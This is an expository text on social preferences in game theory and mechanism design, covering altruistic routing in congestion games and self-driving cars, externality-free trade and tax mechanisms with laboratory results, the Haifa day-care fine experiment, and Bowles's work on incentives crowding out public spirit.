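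In Chen and colleagues' version, the bridges take 2 minutes per car and the totals are 27 and 9, which gives the full ratio of 3. Finn's switch would not change the total there, so an altruistic Finn stays only because he is indifferent. This seems to be typical of extreme cases. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) cites a similar finding for a related class of games, in which players at the worst equilibria are indifferent between staying and moving to the best arrangement. The exact figure of 3 is therefore fragile, but the trap can persist without indifference. With the faster bridges, Finn strictly prefers to stay, and the ratio is still 2.8.

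Altruism makes more arrangements stable, because a driver who minds the effects on others has more reasons not to move. It didn't bring the three drivers to the bad arrangement. If they had started on the short routes, they would have stayed there whether they were selfish or not. The extra stable arrangements also include good ones. Fully altruistic drivers never want to leave the best arrangement, since nobody can lower a total delay that is already as low as possible. For the best equilibrium, Chen and colleagues prove a limit of 2/(1 + *a*), which falls from 2 to 1 as *a* rises from 0 to 1.

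The following table gives these limits for linear delays, as multiples of the lowest possible total.

| Altruism weight | Tiny drivers, worst equilibrium | Large drivers, worst equilibrium | Large drivers, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 2.8 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A toll is of little use to Finn, Gita and Hugo if they are altruistic. They need someone to tell all three to switch at once, and they would gladly obey. Like the managers in team theory, they share a goal but still have to agree on a rule.

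If each large driver picks one of several parallel roads, however, the limit for the worst equilibrium is 4/(3 + *a*), which improves with altruism. This limit assumes that no driver chooses at random. Suppose ten drivers choose at random among ten roads, each of which takes as many minutes as it has cars. Their travel times add up to 19 minutes on average, but would add up to only 10 if each driver took a different road. Chen and colleagues show that choosing at random is an equilibrium here at every level of altruism, because no driver can improve matters by picking a particular road while the others choose at random.

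Altruism can make a bad outcome harder to escape, especially when people share a cost. Suppose ten households split the upkeep of an expensive road, and a cheaper one would serve them equally well. A household that switches alone must pay the full cost of the cheaper road, while the other nine still pay for the old one. Selfish households may therefore stay with a road that costs up to ten times as much as the alternative. With an altruism weight of one half, they may stay even if it costs twenty times as much, because they also care that switching alone adds to the group's total bill. This limit grows without bound as the weight approaches 1.

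### When only some drivers are altruistic

Philip Brown and several co-authors study traffic in which some vehicles are routed altruistically and the rest selfishly. They are thinking of self-driving cars, which a manufacturer or regulator could program to take other people's delay into account. Each vehicle is again a negligible part of the traffic, so the trap that caught Finn cannot occur. Altruism can still do harm, and *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown 2020) calculates how much.

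Brown's worst case has only three roads. A highway always takes 1 hour, a detour always takes just under 2 hours, and a tunnel takes 2*x* hours when a share *x* of all cars use it. Half of the cars are self-driving and are banned from the highway. If every car is routed selfishly, the self-driving half takes the tunnel, the other half takes the highway, and every trip takes 1 hour.

If the self-driving cars are fully altruistic, each one also counts the delay it causes others. One more car in the tunnel delays the others by an hour in total, so an altruistic car treats the tunnel as taking 2 hours and uses the detour. As these cars switch to the detour, the tunnel becomes faster than the highway, and highway drivers move into it until it takes an hour again. The self-driving cars now take almost 2 hours and the others still take 1, so the average is almost 1.5 hours and nobody is better off.

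The altruists go wrong because they take everyone else's route as fixed. They care about the selfish drivers but do not predict them.

Brown proves that when delay grows linearly with traffic, partial altruism can raise total delay to at most 1.5 times its level when everyone is selfish. The limit reaches 1.5 when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic and shrinks to 1 as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 100%. Selfishness can raise total delay to at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. If delay grows with the fourth power of traffic, as traffic engineers often assume, the limits are 3 for partial altruism and about 2.15 for selfishness. Brown's limits apply to series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side.

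They are also worst cases, and the example relies on barring the altruists from the highway. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, prove that a larger share of altruists never increases total delay on a series-parallel network if all drivers can use the same routes and every combination of roads that leads to the destination is open. Pigou's two roads meet both conditions. If even one combination is closed, altruism can increase total delay. In one of Hill and Brown's examples, the total rises from 4 to 5 when half of the traffic becomes altruistic.

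A designer who programs self-driving cars can choose their altruism weight, which a city that tolls human drivers cannot do. But the best weight depends on how many such cars there are, and that changes over time. Hill and Brown, in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, look for a weight that does tolerably well whatever the share. They balance the delay that remains above the optimum if all cars are self-driving, which falls as the weight rises, against the harm that can occur if half of them are, which grows with it. With linear delays, the limits for the two are equal when

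1 + *a*/2 = 4/(3 + 2*a* − *a*²).

The solution is a weight of about 0.29, which makes both limits about 1.14. The designer should therefore make the cars weight other people's delay less than a third as much as their own, even though the goal is only to minimize total delay.

On networks that are not series-parallel, altruists can increase total delay even when they are allowed to use every road. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, give an example with six roads in which total delay rises as the altruistic share of cars grows from zero to about 5%. If the direct road from start to finish is replaced with a different one, total delay falls overall as the altruistic share grows. They also cite a proof by Brown and Jason Marden that if drivers differ in how strongly they respond to tolls, any tolling rule that ignores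 the layout of the network and helps on some networks must do harm on others. This applies to altruism too, because a driver who puts a weight of one half on others' delay behaves like a selfish driver who is charged a toll for the full delay they cause others but responds to only half of it.

Since no rule works everywhere, Yi and Wei ask what a planner can predict about a given network. They assume that the delay on each road is a fixed time plus a part that grows with some power of the traffic, and that this power is the same for every road. Under this assumption, altruists do no harm if all routes pass through the same places in the same order and differ only in which of several parallel roads they take between one place and the next. If all routes take equally long when empty, altruists make no difference. They give congestion more weight than selfish drivers do, but this does not change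 which route looks best when the routes differ only in congestion.

Putting one controller in charge of all the altruistic cars does not help by itself. Yi and Wei prove that if each additional car on a road adds at least as much delay as the one before, a controller who chooses routes at the same time as the human drivers reaches the same equilibria as altruistic cars that each decide alone. The controller still takes the humans' routes as given, which was the mistake in the tunnel.

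A controller that commits to routes first and allows for how human drivers will respond can avoid this mistake. It never has to do worse than selfish cars would, because it can always send its cars where selfish drivers would have gone. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) analyses this kind of control on a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together and cars have to cross each other's paths. As the share of self-driving cars grows, total delay never rises, but it stays level over long ranges and falls only when the share passes certain thresholds. A city could therefore add many of these cars before delay fell.

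## Trade and tax rules that work whatever people feel about others

A city can set the right road toll only if it knows how much drivers care about one another's delay. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016) look for rules that a designer can set without knowing how people feel about each other. Under their rules, nobody's report can help or harm anybody else, however much people like, envy or resent each other. They tested the idea in the laboratory on a trade between two people and on an income tax.

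### A buyer who loses nothing by lying

Iris wants to buy a good from Jonas. Each unit is worth either 1.00 or 1.30 to her. Producing *q* units costs Jonas either 0.1*q*² or 0.325*q*². The designer doesn't know her value or his cost, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Iris reports a value, Jonas reports a cost, and the mechanism sets the quantity and price. The designer assumes that both are selfish and wants to maximise Jonas's expected profit, not group welfare.

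Suppose Jonas's cost is low. If Iris reports the low value, she gets 3.5 units for 3.50. She gains nothing if that report is true, but if each unit is worth 1.30 to her, she gains 0.30 per unit, or 1.05 altogether. To get her to report the high value when it is true, the mechanism must let her gain at least 1.05 by doing so. It offers her 6.5 units, worth 8.45 to her, for 7.40, a gain of exactly 1.05. A lower price would also get her to report truthfully, but it would reduce Jonas's profit. The most profitable mechanism therefore leaves a high-value buyer indifferent between reporting truthfully and understating her value.

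This also explains why a low-value buyer gets only 3.5 units, even though 5 would produce the largest joint gain. Each extra unit in the small order would make it more attractive for a high-value buyer to pretend to be a low-value one, so Jonas would have to cut the price of the large order to keep her choosing it.

In the experiment, Bierbrauer and colleagues adjusted the payoffs slightly so that a high-value buyer would lose two cents by understating their value, because an indifferent buyer might have lied for no reason. The table gives the payoffs in euros, with the buyer's first. Without trade, each person would have 2.68.

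| Buyer's value, seller's cost | Both honest | Only the buyer lies | Only the seller lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 2.68, 5.52 | 1.56, 6.65 | 2.68, 3.88 |
| Low, high | 2.68, 3.56 | 2.33, 3.90 | 2.68, 2.08 |
| High, low | 3.99, 6.65 | 3.97, 5.52 | 3.08, 5.03 |
| High, high | 3.08, 3.90 | 3.06, 3.56 | 3.99, −5.23 |

A high-value Iris can give up two cents to take €1.13 from a low-cost Jonas, or 34 cents from a high-cost one. Why would she want to? One possible reason is that he has more than she does. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this motive in 1999:

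utility = own payoff − *α* × (amount by which the other is ahead) − *β* × (amount by which one is ahead oneself)

An amount counts as zero if that person is not ahead. The weight *β* lies between 0 and 1, and *α* is at least as large as *β* because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

If Jonas's cost is low, Iris is €2.66 behind him when both are honest and €1.55 behind when she understates. Understating narrows the gap by €1.11 and costs her two cents, which is worthwhile if *α* is above about 0.02. If his cost is high, it narrows the gap by only 32 cents, so *α* has to be above about 0.06. Without the two-cent adjustment, any *α* above zero would be enough.

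Matthew Rabin's theory of reciprocity gives a different reason, which is that people judge each other by what they could have done instead. A low-cost Jonas who tells the truth could have claimed a high cost and left Iris with 3.08 instead of 3.99. She takes this as kindness and doesn't want to hurt him. A high-cost Jonas who tells the truth could have claimed a low cost, which would have given her 3.99. Rabin's formula counts his honesty as unkind and predicts that she will retaliate, which seems harsh because the lie would have ruined him. The two theories therefore disagree about when buyers will lie.

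### Removing the power to help or harm

Bierbrauer and colleagues call a mechanism externality-free if an honest participant's payoff does not depend on what the other participant reports. They worked out the most profitable mechanism of this kind for the same buyer and seller.

| Buyer's value, seller's cost | Both honest | Only the buyer lies | Only the seller lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 2.68, 5.33 | 0.97, 5.33 | 2.68, 4.86 |
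| Low, high | 2.68, 4.21 | 2.66, 4.21 | 2.68, 4.19 |
| High, low | 3.43, 5.33 | 3.41, 5.33 | 3.43, 5.31 |
| High, high | 3.43, 4.21 | 3.24, 4.21 | 3.43, −6.57 |

If Jonas has a low cost and reports it honestly, he now gets 5.33 whatever Iris does. The designer achieves this by changing the payments along with the quantity. A high-value Iris gets 6.5 units for 7.85 if Jonas reports a low cost, and 2 units for 2.00 if he reports a high one, so she gains 0.60 either way.

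The proof that people stay honest needs only one assumption about them, which is that people pick the choice that gives them more when both choices leave the other person with the same payoff.

1. Because the mechanism is externality-free, Jonas gets the same payoff whatever she reports.
2. Her possible reports therefore differ only in what she gets herself.
3. By the assumption, she picks the report that gives her the most.
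4. The mechanism is incentive-compatible for selfish people, so that report is the truth.

The same steps apply to Jonas. The assumption holds under Fehr and Schmidt's theory, Rabin's theory and simple altruism, however strong the feelings are. The designer doesn't need to know which theory is right.

The guarantee is weaker than Vickrey's in one way, because it depends on the other person being honest. If Jonas had a high cost but claimed a low one, Iris's report would determine whether he got 4.19 or lost 6.57, so her feelings about him would matter again.

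### What the buyers did

Bierbrauer and colleagues had 63 pairs of students at the University of Cologne use the conventional mechanism and 64 other pairs use the externality-free one. Each student kept the same role throughout, saw both people's payoffs, and made one choice in each of the four situations. They learned the results only at the end, and one randomly chosen situation determined their pay.

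Under the conventional mechanism, 8 of the 63 high-value buyers understated their value to a low-cost seller and 10 did so to a high-cost seller, which together make up 14% of these decisions. Under the externality-free mechanism, only 1 of the 64 high-value buyers did so to a low-cost seller and 2 to a high-cost seller. No low-value buyer lied under either mechanism, and sellers almost never did.

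The comparison is cleaner for low-cost sellers, because a buyer who understated lost 2 cents under both mechanisms but hurt the seller only under the conventional one. With high-cost sellers, the externality-free mechanism also raised the buyer's loss for understating from 2 cents to 19, so some buyers may have become honest simply because lying cost them more.

Neither theory fits the pattern of lying well. Under Rabin's, the eight buyers had no reason to hurt a low-cost seller. If buyers dislike inequality, they should lie to low-cost sellers at least as often as to high-cost ones, since lying to low-cost sellers takes a smaller *α*. Instead, 8 lied to low-cost sellers and 10 to high-cost ones, though that difference is too small to settle anything. The low number of liars overall is more surprising, because Fehr and Schmidt estimate that about half of people often act fairly, and here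 even a faint dislike of being behind should have been enough to make buyers lie. Some buyers may have cared about the total, which falls by more than a euro when they understate to a low-cost seller.

### Better behaviour and lower profit

If everyone is honest, the seller ends up with an average of €4.91 under the conventional mechanism and €4.77 under the externality-free one. If every high-value buyer understates, the conventional average falls to €4.54. The externality-free mechanism is therefore more profitable only if the share of high-value buyers who understate is above

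(4.91 − 4.77) / (4.91 − 4.54) ≈ 38%.

The actual share was 14%. Sellers got €4.82 on average under the conventional mechanism and €4.77 under the other, though a difference this small could be due to chance. A mechanism that controls behaviour therefore does not necessarily achieve the objective, and a seller may prefer one that some buyers abuse.

The externality-free mechanism earns less when everyone is honest because a high-value buyer must gain the same amount whatever the seller's cost is. If the designer offers a low-value buyer more units from a low-cost seller, a high-value buyer gains more by pretending to have a low value. The mechanism then has to leave her more whether the seller's cost is low or high, so the designer cuts this trade from 3.5 units to 2.

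Since sellers hardly ever lied, Bierbrauer and colleagues tried a mechanism that removed only the buyer's influence over what the seller got. If payments from buyers and to sellers have to balance only on average, the conventional mechanism can pay the seller in several ways that have the same average. They chose payments that gave a low-cost seller 6.09 and a high-cost seller 3.73, whatever the buyer reported. The average is still 4.91, so nothing is lost if people are selfish.

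Another 63 pairs used this version. Only one high-value buyer understated their value to a low-cost seller, and sellers got €4.90 on average, significantly more than under either of the other mechanisms. But seven buyers still understated their value to a high-cost seller, although they could no longer affect the seller's payoff. Ill will or envy can't explain this, so some of the ten who did the same under the conventional mechanism may also have been careless.

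Luck also explains some of the extra profit. Under the conventional mechanism, one high-cost seller claimed a low cost and lost about €9. The payoffs imply that this one person accounts for nearly half of the 8-cent difference between €4.82 and €4.90. The buyers' understatements cost sellers only about 5 cents on average. The design also depends on knowing in advance which lies will tempt people, and in this case it took an experiment to find out.

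### Taxing people by their own income or by comparing them

For the tax, the designer's objective is group welfare, measured as the sum of Kofi's and Lena's utilities. Kofi is more skilled, so he can produce the same output as Lena with less effort. Both of them know this, but the designer knows only that one of them is more skilled.

The total is highest if both consume the same amount and Kofi produces more. In the experiment's example, each consumes 5.53 units, while Kofi produces 7.66 and Lena 3.40. Kofi would then prefer to be taken for the less skilled one, since he would consume the same amount and work less.

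The economist James Mirrlees studied taxes that depend only on a person's own income. Such a tax must let Kofi keep enough of what he produces to make revealing his skill worthwhile, so it can't reach the highest total. In 1993 Thomas Piketty showed that the designer can do better by comparing the reports. If both people claim to be less skilled, one of them must be lying, and each has to produce 4.62 units but can consume only 3.30, so Kofi loses slightly by lying. Among selfish people, honesty is a dominant strategy, and the total is as high as possible.

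| Tax scheme | Both honest: Kofi, Lena | Total | Kofi claims low skill: Kofi, Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrlees | 3.72, 3.26 | 6.98 | 3.70, 3.26 | 6.96 |
| Piketty | 3.08, 3.98 | 7.06 | 3.06, 2.32 | 5.38 |

Under Piketty's scheme, if Kofi is honest, he ends up behind Lena because he works harder for the same consumption. He can move ahead by giving up 0.02 to take 1.66 from her. Under Mirrlees's scheme he can't affect her, so that scheme is externality-free without adjustment.

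Bierbrauer and colleagues had 63 pairs of students use each scheme, with each student deciding once as the skilled person and once as the less skilled one. Skilled people hid their skill in 21 of 126 decisions (17%) under Piketty's scheme and in 4 of 126 (3%) under Mirrlees's. Average welfare was higher under Mirrlees's scheme (6.93) than under Piketty's (6.78), although Piketty's is better in theory.

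People were about as ready to misreport in the tax experiment as in the trade experiment, but it takes fewer lies to cancel the tax scheme's advantage. Piketty's scheme gains only 0.08 over Mirrlees's when everyone is honest and loses 1.68 each time a skilled person lies, so its advantage disappears if about 5% of skilled people lie. In the trade experiment, 38% of high-value buyers would have to lie to cancel the mechanism's advantage.

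### Converting other mechanisms

Designers can often get the benefits of externality-freeness from a weaker condition. Bierbrauer and Netzer (2016), in *Mechanism Design and Intentions*, require only that nobody's report can change what an honest person *expects* to gain, averaged over what the other person's private information might be. They show how to convert any mechanism in which honesty is best on average for selfish people into one that meets this condition. The designer calculates what each participant would expect to gain given his or her own report, and sets the payments so that an honest participant always ends up with that gain. The decisions, the expected revenue and everyone's expected payoff stay the same.

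Bartling and Netzer converted the second-price auction in this way. In their version, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and every bidder receives a bonus that depends only on their own bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. A bid of 80 then earns a bonus of 31.60. If a bidder with a value of 80 bids honestly, she ends up with 31.60 whether she wins or loses, since winning means paying 80 for something worth 80 to her, so a spiteful rival can't hurt her.

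She also has no reason to bid anything else. If she bid 60, she would gain 20 whenever she won, or 11.90 on average, but her bonus would fall to 17.70, for a total of 29.60. If she bid 100, her bonus would be 49.50, but she would almost always overpay by 20, so her average total would again be 29.60.

In Bartling and Netzer's experiment, 70 people played each kind of auction. People overbid in the second-price auction but not in the bonus auction, where they bid 0.4 points below their values on average. Average bids in the bonus auction did not change significantly when a computer replaced the rival, as one would expect if bidders had nothing to gain from targeting each other.

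Yet the bonus auction did not clearly work better. Its bids were more scattered, and the object went to the bidder with the highest value about 90% of the time in both auctions. The seller's average revenue fell from 38.04 to 34.04, because overbidding had raised it. Sellers have more reason to use the bonus auction if bidders own shares in one another and would otherwise bid too low.

The conversion also means that honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. It is best only if rivals bid honestly too and the designer is right about how likely each value is. If high values are rare, the bonuses for high bids have to be large, and a seller who happens to face two high bidders may lose money.

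No ordinary auction can combine a dominant strategy with full externality-freeness. Suppose Ada and Ben are bidding for a painting worth either 9 or 10 to Ada, and in both cases she wins if Ben bids 7 and loses if he bids 12. For his bid to make no difference to her, she must pay exactly 10 more for winning than for losing when her value is 10, and exactly 9 more when it is 9. Her payments for the two reports must therefore differ for at least one of Ben's bids. Both reports give her the same result at that bid, so if her true value is the one that costs more to report, she would do better to report the other. The trade mechanism avoids this contradiction because a change in the seller's report never moves high-value and low-value buyers between the same two quantities.

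### Motives that the rules do not cover

The proof fails for people who would harm themselves even when no one else's payoff changed. For example, someone with a *β* above 1 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula would throw money away to avoid being ahead. Such people are probably rare, and Fehr and Schmidt exclude them by assumption.

Feelings about things other than payoffs are a bigger problem. Bartling and Netzer note that their auction deals only with effects on rivals' overall payoffs, so a bidder who minds which rival gets the object may still misreport. People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. After the auctions, participants could spend money to win a contest with no prize. Those who spent more tended to bid higher in every version of the auction, although the link was statistically significant only when they played against a computer.

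Participants may also have feelings about whoever runs the mechanism. In the externality-free trade, a high-value Iris who honestly reports her value to a low-cost Jonas pays 7.85 while he receives 6.35, so the organiser keeps 1.50. If she understates her value, she pays 2.00 and he receives 2.52, so the organiser loses 0.52. Understating no longer hurts Jonas, but Iris can still use it to hurt the organiser at a cost to herself of two cents. In the tax example, Kofi likewise leaves the treasury with less money if he hides his skill under Mirrlees's scheme. The experiments had no participant in the organiser's position, so they could not show whether people would hurt the organiser in this way.

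They also left out much of what makes real bargaining difficult, since both people knew each other's values and costs, and each could choose between only two reports. In a large market, however, a mechanism may be externality-free without giving anything up, because one shopper can't noticeably change the prices that others pay.

### Using people's feelings instead of blocking them

A designer who knows that people return kindness may be able to do better than with selfish people. In the version of Rabin's theory that Bierbrauer and Netzer use,

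utility = own expected payoff + *y* × one's kindness to the other × the other's kindness to oneself,

where *y* is the weight a person puts on reciprocity. Kindness is the difference between what someone gives the other person and the midpoint between the most and the least they could reasonably have given.

Suppose the designer wants a buyer and a seller to trade whenever there is something to gain, and to split the gain equally. Selfish people would spoil this by misreporting. Reciprocal people would too, because honest reports give each person only the midpoint, so neither counts as kind. Bierbrauer and Netzer add an option that lets the seller overcharge, and a matching one for the buyer. A seller who doesn't overcharge then counts as kind. The designer can set the overcharge so that this kindness equals 1/*y*, which makes the buyer value the seller's payoff as much as her own. If the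 buyer's option does the same for the seller, both want the largest total payoff, so they report honestly and neither uses the extra option.

This makes the two act as a team, but the designer has to know *y*, and a selfish seller would overcharge. Bierbrauer and Netzer prove that if participants might be selfish, reciprocity cannot make new outcomes possible when outcomes depend only on material values and costs.

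Daske and March (2023), in *Efficient Incentives with Social Preferences*, allow for selfish people and use the fact that nobody knows how much the others care. In their example, two people are each equally likely to be selfish or altruistic, where an altruist values the other's money half as much as their own. Each reports their type. If both say selfish, each pays $1 to a third person. If both say altruistic, each receives $1 from the third person. If their reports differ, the one who said altruistic pays the other $2. The third person breaks even on average.

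A selfish player gains 50 cents on average by being honest and would lose 50 cents by lying. An honest altruist loses 50 cents on average but expects the other player to gain $1.50, which is worth 75 cents to the altruist. Both types therefore want to play, even if the third person charges each of them 10 cents.

Daske and March prove that any group of three or more can use games like this, without outside money, to make an efficient agreement acceptable to members who would otherwise refuse it. The proof requires that people's concern for others stays within certain limits, that everyone has a good idea of how such concern varies, and that payments can be as large as necessary. In their example, money goes on average from altruists to selfish people.

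## Fines for late parents at day-care centres

Bierbrauer and colleagues design rules that work whatever people feel about one another, but they treat those feelings as fixed. A fine or payment may change them. The usual example is a small experiment in Haifa, Israel.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres between January and June 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and if parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract set no penalty for lateness. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. Parents paid it to the owner at the end of the month. At the start of week 17 the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers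 kept counting until week 20. The other four centres never had a fine.

The ten-shekel fine would have paid a babysitter for 30 to 40 minutes. Parents rarely came after 4:30, so the fine was close to the market price of the extra care. By comparison, the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
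|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals, slightly fewer than before. The number then rose to more than twice its original level and stayed there after the fine ended. Even at the end, only about 11% of pick-ups were late, compared with 5% at the beginning.

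### Doubts about the data

A reader's comment on the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024) objects that lateness varied a lot at some centres, so four weeks may be too short to establish what was normal. One centre had 35 late arrivals one week and 10 the next. Comparing the centres answers much of this objection. Once the fine was in force, average lateness rose by at least five arrivals a week at every centre that had it, and by less than one at every centre that didn't. If the fine had made no difference, the chance of randomly picking exactly the six centres with the largest rises would have been 1 in 210. (Gneezy and Rustichini started with twelve centres and dropped two that had incomplete records, which makes the comparison slightly less clean.)

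This calculation depends on the records being accurate. The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted by Econlib in 2005, complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' figures and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports a repeat of the experiment at ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again at the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The same result from a different team would be more convincing. Other researchers described the Haifa situation in an online survey, and respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late and that they would go back to their old habits once it ended. But survey respondents may not be good at predicting what they would do on a busy afternoon.

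### Guilt, or a lesson about the manager

Gneezy and Rustichini offer several explanations. The main one is that parents learned from the fine how lenient the manager was, and it doesn't involve morals. Before the fine, parents didn't know whether the manager would put up with frequent lateness or expel the child. When she charged them 10 shekels, they concluded that nothing worse was coming. Cancelling the fine did not make her look stricter, so they kept arriving late. Gneezy and Rustichini also present this as a game in which every parent is perfectly rational and selfish. Some managers can expel children and others can only impose fines, and parents cannot tell which kind they have until the manager acts.

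Gneezy and Rustichini's alternative explanation is based on social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine may have turned it into a service they could buy whenever it suited them. This explains why lateness rose but not why it stayed high after the fine ended, when the waiting should have become a favour again. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

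Parents may also have cared about the trouble they caused, which depends on how many others are late. If a teacher is already waiting with one child, a second late parent adds almost no trouble. The fine could have tipped a centre from having few late parents to having many, and lateness would then sustain itself.

The data don't show which explanation is right. In the second study, lateness rose most among families who had often been late before the fine. Those families presumably had the most to gain from being late, but either guilt or worry about the manager's reaction could have been holding them back.

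### Hume's maxim

In 1742 Hume advised lawmakers to suppose every man a knave, but he immediately added that this is "false in fact". The maxim is meant to protect against knaves whom the designer can't identify in advance. For example, a tax office that relies on honesty loses money to every cheat, but it can collect from everyone if it checks their figures. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 book draft, Bowles observes that economists defend the assumption of selfishness "on grounds of prudence". Machiavelli had given lawmakers similar advice two centuries before Hume.

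Planning for knaves is an attractive precaution if it does little harm, and the maxim assumes that treating decent people as knaves does none. That would be true if incentives simply added to people's existing goodwill, an assumption economists call separability. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, argues that this assumption is often false because rules can change people's motives. The economist Bruno Frey had already warned that people may become knaves under a constitution designed for them.

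Bowles uses the Haifa day-care centres as an example of Hume's maxim failing, but whether they are one depends on why more parents came late after the fine was introduced. If the fine removed their guilt, the maxim did fail there. If they instead learned from the fine that the manager would impose nothing worse than 10 shekels, they were self-interested all along, as the maxim assumes. In that case the mistake was to overlook what self-interested parents would infer from the fine, and a designer who followed the maxim would not have let them find out that the worst penalty was so small.

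The same ambiguity affects another of Bowles's cases. In December 2001 Boston's fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firemen called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in the following year. Bowles thinks the firemen felt insulted, which is plausible, but some may have treated the 15 days as an allowance to use up.

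### Four ways to lose public spirit

Laboratory experiments can separate motives from other influences better than a field study at day-care centres can. Bowles reviewed 41 such experiments, most with anonymous players and real money. He found that separability usually failed, and he lists four reasons why.

Incentives may lead people to think that selfishness is appropriate. Villagers in Colombia who lived off a forest played a game in which each decided how much to take from a common resource. At first they took an amount about midway between what was best for each individually and what was best for the group. The experimenters then let some groups talk face to face, and these groups took less. Other groups couldn't talk but faced inspections and fines for taking too much. The fines were too small to make restraint profitable. Players in these groups still began close to the group's best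 level, but by the last three rounds they were choosing almost exactly what a selfish person would. They gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the players who could talk did. This comparison measures their loss of restraint, not the damage to the forest, because the fines also reduced the amount a selfish player would take.

People may also learn to be selfish over time. In an experiment by Falkinger and colleagues, an incentive scheme was very effective at raising contributions to a common fund. When the scheme ended, people who had played under it contributed 26% less than people who had never experienced it. But an experiment lasting a few hours is weak evidence of how people form lasting values, and markets may make people less selfish. In 15 small-scale societies in Africa, Asia and Latin America, people from communities that traded more made more generous offers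 to anonymous partners.

Control can take the satisfaction out of doing something voluntarily. In an experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, one player acted as an employee and chose how much to produce, at their own expense, for another player who acted as the employer. The employer could first impose a minimum. Employees produced less when the employer did so, which selfish employees would have had no reason to do. When the minimum was at its lowest, employers who imposed it earned half as much as those who didn't. Bowles also describes a study in which children under two willingly helped an adult reach an object. They helped 40% less after an adult had rewarded them with a toy for helping.

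The employees in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment also took the minimum as a sign of distrust. This illustrates the last item on Bowles's list, that people draw conclusions about whoever chose the incentive. In an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach, investors sent money to another player, asked for a certain amount back, and could threaten a fine if they got less. Threatening the fine reduced repayments, while publicly giving up the option increased them. The one-third of investors who gave it up earned 50% more than the others. The threat reduced repayments by only 8% when the investor asked for an equal split, but by 38% when the investor asked for most of the gains. So the threat offended people mainly when it was used to enforce an unfair demand. When the fines come from fellow players who have nothing to gain, low contributors often respond by giving more.

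A designer whose objective is profit may still choose an incentive that damages goodwill. In an experiment with Swiss students by Fehr and Gächter, employers' profits were more than twice as high with the contracts that theory recommends as with reliance on trust. But employees earned less than half as much, and the combined gain was smaller.

### When an incentive backfires

Suppose a person's contribution *c* depends on an incentive *s* and on public spirit *v*, which itself depends on *s*. The total effect of raising the incentive slightly is

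d*c*/d*s* = ∂*c*/∂*s* + (∂*c*/∂*v*) × *v*′(*s*).

The first term is the incentive's direct effect, which is positive. The second is its effect through public spirit. Economists call this effect crowding out when the incentive weakens public spirit (*v*′(*s*) is negative) and crowding in when the incentive strengthens it. The incentive backfires when the loss from crowding out is larger than the direct gain.

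This formula applies to small changes, but introducing an incentive may cause a sudden jump. Suppose a parent feels guilt worth 15 shekels each time she is late, and a fine of any size removes that guilt. A fine of 10 shekels makes lateness 5 shekels cheaper for her than before, while a fine of 20 makes it 5 shekels more expensive. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar when they paid students to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. All the students received 60 shekels for taking part. Those who got an extra 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those who got nothing extra and those who got an extra 1 or 3 shekels.

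Bowles and the original researchers accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness in Haifa. Bowles cautions, however, that a designer can't put a price on everything that matters. A fire department can dock pay for absence, but it would struggle to measure and pay for bravery.

### The best subsidy

One might expect a designer who knows about crowding out to use incentives less. Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, show that this is often wrong. In their model, citizens contribute to a public project and receive a subsidy *s* for each unit they contribute. The moral satisfaction of contributing a unit is

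*v* = *v*₀ + λ*s*,

where λ is the change in satisfaction for each extra dollar of subsidy. Citizens keep contributing until the cost of one more unit equals everything they get from it, which is their own share of the project's benefit plus *s* plus *v*₀ + λ*s*. An extra dollar of subsidy therefore raises the reward for contributing by 1 + λ dollars.

- If λ is 0, the subsidy and public spirit simply add up.
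- If λ is positive, there is crowding in, and the subsidy works better than expected.
- If λ is between −1 and 0, crowding out weakens the subsidy, but it still raises contributions.
- If λ is below −1, the subsidy reduces contributions.

A successful incentive is therefore no proof that public spirit has survived, because contributions rise whenever λ is above −1.

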